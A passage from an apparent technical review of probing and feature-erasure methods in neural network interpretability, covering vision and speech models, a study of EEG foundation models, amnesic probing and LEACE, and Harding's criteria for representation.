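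A low reverse R² isn't necessarily a defect. In the DINOv3 family, the largest of three models had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26). A larger model may represent more properties of an image, so the 12 positions make up a smaller share of its representation. Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect general-purpose networks to be linear world models, because these networks serve many tasks besides locating a few objects.

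### The same reversal in speech models

With several features in the regression, researchers can compare how much each contributes to a representation. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, call this an encoding probe. They predicted the activations of speech and text models from groups of features, such as speaker identity, speech sounds and grammar. They then left out one group g at a time:

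contribution of g = R²(all groups) − R²(all groups except g)

For the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures don't show which feature matters more to the representation, because the tasks differ in labels and difficulty. Leaving out speech sounds or acoustic measurements such as pitch reduced the encoding probe's performance more than leaving out the speaker.

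The gap between the two methods was largest after Shen and colleagues trained wav2vec2 further to identify speakers. In the top layers, speaker identity then explained nearly all the variance, and leaving out speech sounds made almost no difference. An ordinary probe could still identify the sounds from those layers much more accurately than always guessing the most common sound.

The contributions of different groups are hard to compare because some groups contain more numbers than others. Shen and colleagues described each word with 100 numbers and the acoustics with 25. When they cut the word description to 25 numbers, it kept only 57% of its contribution on average. They consider comparisons of the same feature across models more reliable. They didn't include an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of each contribution came from training.

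They also found that grammar contributes to BERT's activations beyond what the word descriptions explain. Some of that contribution may come from position, because their grammar group included the word's place in the sentence and the sentence's length, and BERT adds a vector for each token's position to its input.

### Fixed and trained readouts

A probe that researchers retrain at every stage of a network's training can improve because the representation has changed or because the probe has found a better direction in it. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, compared such probes with 256 random directions that they chose once and never changed. The feature was the error that the finished network would make on each example. They trained networks to estimate which way surfaces face, to classify images and to fill in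 a missing square. The table gives the squared correlation with the feature, averaged over the random directions in the fixed columns:

| Task | Fixed, before | Fixed, after | Trained probe, before | Trained probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface directions | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.093 | 0.187 |
| Classification | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.189 |
| Filling in | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.062 | 0.201 |

In classification, the trained probe's score rose about seventeenfold while the fixed directions' score hardly changed. Both scores rose in the other tasks. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk also use a measure that matches the reverse R² for a single factor, except that it divides by the average squared length of the activations instead of their variance. This measure also barely changed in classification, from 0.0025 before training to 0.0024 after.

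Scores for fixed directions need a ceiling, as reverse scores do. The classification network's representation has 192 entries. If the variance were the same in every direction and one direction matched the feature perfectly, the squared correlation between the feature and a random direction would average only 1/192, or about 0.005. A score could also stay the same if the feature became easier to predict while the variance spread over more directions, because the two changes can offset each other.

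## Signal features in EEG models: from decodable to used

The scores for vision and speech models depended on choices such as the ridge penalty, and researchers who make such choices after seeing the results can easily favour the answer they expect. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) set in advance the rule for when it would call a feature encoded. It then erased each encoded feature to test whether the network used it.

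An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Clinicians summarise these recordings with hand-designed features, such as the power in the alpha band (8 to 13 cycles per second) or the correlation between electrodes. The study lists 63 such features. It uses three networks, CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM, which learned from large collections of unlabelled recordings. It also uses five tasks, which are detecting depression, detecting stress, detecting seizures, distinguishing types of seizure and identifying sleep stages. The study calls each of the 945 combinations of network, task and feature a unit.

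### The rule for "encoded"

For each unit, the study follows these steps:

1. Run the network on short segments of EEG, and average the activations in each of its 12 layers into a vector of 200 entries.
2. Fit a ridge regression from each layer's vector to the feature on the training segments, and choose one of four penalties by the validation R².
3. Choose the layer with the highest validation R².
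4. Repeat the regressions with the feature's values shuffled among the training segments, and again with random numbers in place of the feature.

The feature passes if its validation R² is at least 0.04 and at least 0.01 above both controls. Most features consist of six summary numbers, such as the mean and maximum over the electrodes, so the R² is an average over them, with negative values set to zero.

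Of the 945 units, 847 passed (89.6%). For frequency-band features, the median R² was between 0.7 and 0.85 in every network and task. But a probe that explains only 4% of a feature's variance can pass, so features counted as "encoded" vary widely in how decodable they are.

An appendix adds two conditions: no single summary number may supply more than 90% of a feature's total R², and the best layer must beat the second-best by at least 0.002. Under the second condition, a feature with an R² of 0.800 in one layer and 0.799 in the next would fail, even though a probe can decode it well from both. Some of the 98 units that failed may therefore be decodable.

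### Choosing a layer

The highest of 12 validation scores tends to be too high, because the choice favours layers that happened to do well on those segments. Suppose a feature's true R² is 0.03 in every layer, and the validation scores vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the 12 then averages about 0.046, which is above the threshold, but the chosen layer averages 0.03 on new segments. Scores from neighbouring layers usually rise and fall together, so the real excess is probably smaller.

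The study therefore measured the effects of erasure on a separate test set, with recordings from people who appear in neither of the other sets. However, the 847 passes are based on the same validation scores that were used to choose the layer and the penalty. This hardly matters for an R² of 0.7, but some features near 0.04 may have passed by luck. The study also applied the rule to the test set, but didn't use the result to choose which features to erase, since that would have biased the later measurements.

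### What shuffled targets control for

Shuffling keeps a feature's values but breaks their connection to the recordings, so a probe can predict the shuffled values on validation data only by chance or through a flaw in the procedure. Its R² on that data should be close to zero or negative, so the required margin of 0.01 matters only in the unusual case that a control scores above 0.03. In a control task that gives each word a fixed random tag, by contrast, a probe can memorise the tags and predict them in new sentences.

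A probe on an untrained network can also score above a shuffled-target baseline, especially when the feature is a simple function of the signal, such as its variance, so beating that baseline doesn't show that the network learned the feature in training. The study has no untrained-network baseline, so its results don't establish that pretraining made the features decodable.

A comparison with shuffled targets also does not show that the probe reads the intended feature. Stronger signals have more power in every frequency band, so a probe for alpha power could score well by detecting the signal's overall strength.

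### Erasing the encoded features

To erase a feature, the study computes the covariance of each of the feature's summary numbers with the 200 entries in the chosen layer, which gives one direction per summary number. It then removes the activation's components along these directions and runs the rest of the network unchanged. This is a simplified version of LEACE, which removes all linear information about a feature while changing the activations as little as possible.

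An encoded feature counts as used if erasing it lowers the network's test score, the drop remains significant after a correction for testing 63 features, and erasing random directions does less damage. In total, 648 units passed, and 199 were decodable but not shown to be used. The table gives the number of used features out of 63:

| Task | Test segments | CSBrain | CBraMod | LaBraM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
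| Depression | 1,211 | 37 | 53 | 47 |
| Stress | 192 | 6 | 47 | 29 |
| Sleep stages | 8,700 | 47 | 57 | 54 |
| Seizure type | 105 | 45 | 47 | 42 |
| Seizure detection | 14,252 | 42 | 32 | 63 |

Fifty of the 63 features passed in all three networks on at least two tasks. The networks may still rely on the 199 decodable features that failed. With only 192 test segments for stress, a small drop in performance is hard to distinguish from noise, and a linear eraser can leave behind a nonlinear trace of a feature that the network could still use.

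The significance test also makes it hard to find a network that uses only a few features. The study estimates p-values from 128 random resamplings of the test segments, so the smallest possible value is 1/129, or 0.0078. Under the stated correction, a single significant feature among 63 would need a p-value below about 0.0008, so at least ten features must reach the minimum for any to pass. CSBrain has only six features for stress, presumably because the other conditions excluded some that passed this test.

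The resampling treats segments as independent, but many come from the same person and are likely to resemble each other, so the p-values are probably too small.

### Earlier evidence that decodable features can go unused

The erasure test comes from work on language models. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) erased six grammatical and semantic properties from BERT's final vectors and measured how well BERT still predicted words. They trained linear classifiers for a property, removed the directions these classifiers used, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than guessing the most common label. Linear probes had found the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing this property didn't reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words.

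Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy doesn't predict a property's importance. From their results for the six properties, we calculated a rank correlation of −0.09 between probe accuracy and the loss from erasure. (The paper gives 8.5, which can't be a correlation.) But they ranked the probes by raw accuracy, which favours properties with one very common label. For named entities, the probe scored 93.5%, while always guessing the most common label would score 86.1%. If we rank the properties by the probe's lead over this baseline, the correlation rises to 0.77.

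Six properties are too few to make either correlation trustworthy. The number of erased directions also ranged from 22 to 738, out of 768 dimensions, and the loss was larger for properties that required erasing more directions. The result for phrase beginnings is better evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing properties.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested, without erasure, whether a probe can recover a feature that a network doesn't need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense couldn't help. A probe then recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a probe on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that both networks started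 with.

### Erasing more than the feature

The main objection to erasure is that it can remove other information that the network needs. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) tested this with classifiers trained to ignore a concept. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences and was trained to ignore negation words such as "never", which are more common in contradictions. Repeatedly erasing negation should not have affected its accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

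A small example shows why a better eraser doesn't solve the problem. Let a signal t and a feature z each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The network stores them in separate entries and reads only t. To remove every linear trace of z, LEACE has to change t as well, because t partly predicts z. It replaces t with

t − 0.5z

which has a correlation of only 0.87 with the original t. The network does worse, although it never read z. The simplified method in the EEG study gives 0.8t − 0.4z, which has the same correlation with t.

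The random-direction control partly answers the objection. It erases the same number of directions, chosen at random, to measure how much damage any erasure of that size would do. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the tests on BERT, and in two of them erasing random directions did more damage than erasing the targeted ones. For detailed part-of-speech tags, the original method removed 765 directions and left word-prediction accuracy at 14.6%, but removing 765 random directions left it at 4.9%. LEACE removed 45 directions and lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 71.0%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94.0%.

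LEACE therefore passes the control, but erasing z in the small example would pass it too. With 200 entries, erasing a few random directions would barely change t, so z would count as used. The control shows that the erased directions matter more than typical ones, but it doesn't show that the feature is the reason.

The EEG study's random-direction control is also rather weak. Six random directions out of 200 contain, on average, 3% of the activations' variance. The targeted directions tend to contain more, because covariance is often large where the activations vary a lot. A fairer comparison would erase directions computed from shuffled feature values, since chance covariances also tend to be largest in high-variance directions. The study ran this control but didn't require features to pass it. The targeted drop only had to exceed the random one, however slightly, which would happen about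 half the time if the targeted directions were no different from random ones.

Many of the 63 features are so closely related that erasing one largely erases another. For example, the list includes both the signal's variance and its standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The study groups strongly correlated features when comparing feature families, but counts them separately among the 648.

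Kumar and colleagues recommend testing an eraser on a classifier known to ignore the feature. In the EEG study, researchers could train the final classifier on segments with nearly the same alpha power and then erase alpha power. If performance fell, the drop would measure how much the erasure damaged other information the classifier uses.

### Can the used features replace the network?

Finally, the study trained a simple classifier on the features that counted as used. On average, it recovered 79.3% of the network's advantage over a classifier that received random numbers. Random numbers are a very weak baseline, however, and the study also reports a classifier that received only the energy in five frequency bands, which recovers about 82% by the same calculation. This band-energy classifier did better than the one trained on the used features on both seizure tasks in all three networks,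 and worse on sleep stages. The 79.3% therefore shows that standard EEG features are good at these tasks, but it is little evidence that erasure identified the ones the networks rely on.

### Harding's criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding sets out three criteria for saying that part of a network represents a property: information, use and misrepresentation. Harding draws them from the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

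The information criterion requires a probe that predicts the property on new data. The EEG study meets it easily for the frequency bands. For features near the threshold of 0.04, the answer depends on how accurate the probe must be, which Harding does not specify.

To meet the use criterion, researchers have to reduce the information about the property without changing what plausible probes can recover about other properties, and the network's output has to get worse in an expected way. The EEG study erases the feature and measures the loss, but it doesn't check whether the erasure changed the other features, which would be easy because it already has probes for all 63. Harding accepts that two correlated properties may be impossible to separate, in which case there may be no fact about which of them the network represents. This seems reasonable for the signal's variance and standard deviation.

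The study also doesn't test whether erasing a feature causes the errors one would expect. Alpha waves are typical of relaxed wakefulness, so erasing alpha power should mainly make the network confuse being awake with light sleep. A fall in the overall score doesn't show which classes were confused. In LaBraM's task on seizure types, erasing any one of five features lowered the score from 0.70 to about 0.17. The three types are roughly equally common, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would also score about 0.17. The network seems to have failed completely, so these drops are little evidence of what each feature contributed.

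The misrepresentation criterion requires that the network can be wrong about the property and that correcting the error improves its output. The EEG study doesn't test this, and erasure can't test it, because it removes a value without supplying a better one. The board edits in chess and Othello and the edits used in causal editing scores for sparse autoencoders come closer to testing it, because they supply a specific new value.

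A similar test should be possible for EEG, because researchers can compute the true value of every feature from the recording. They could find segments that a network misclassifies and for which the probe's estimate of alpha power is wrong. They could then shift the activation until the estimate matches the true value, while changing the estimates of other features as little as possible, and check whether the classification improves.
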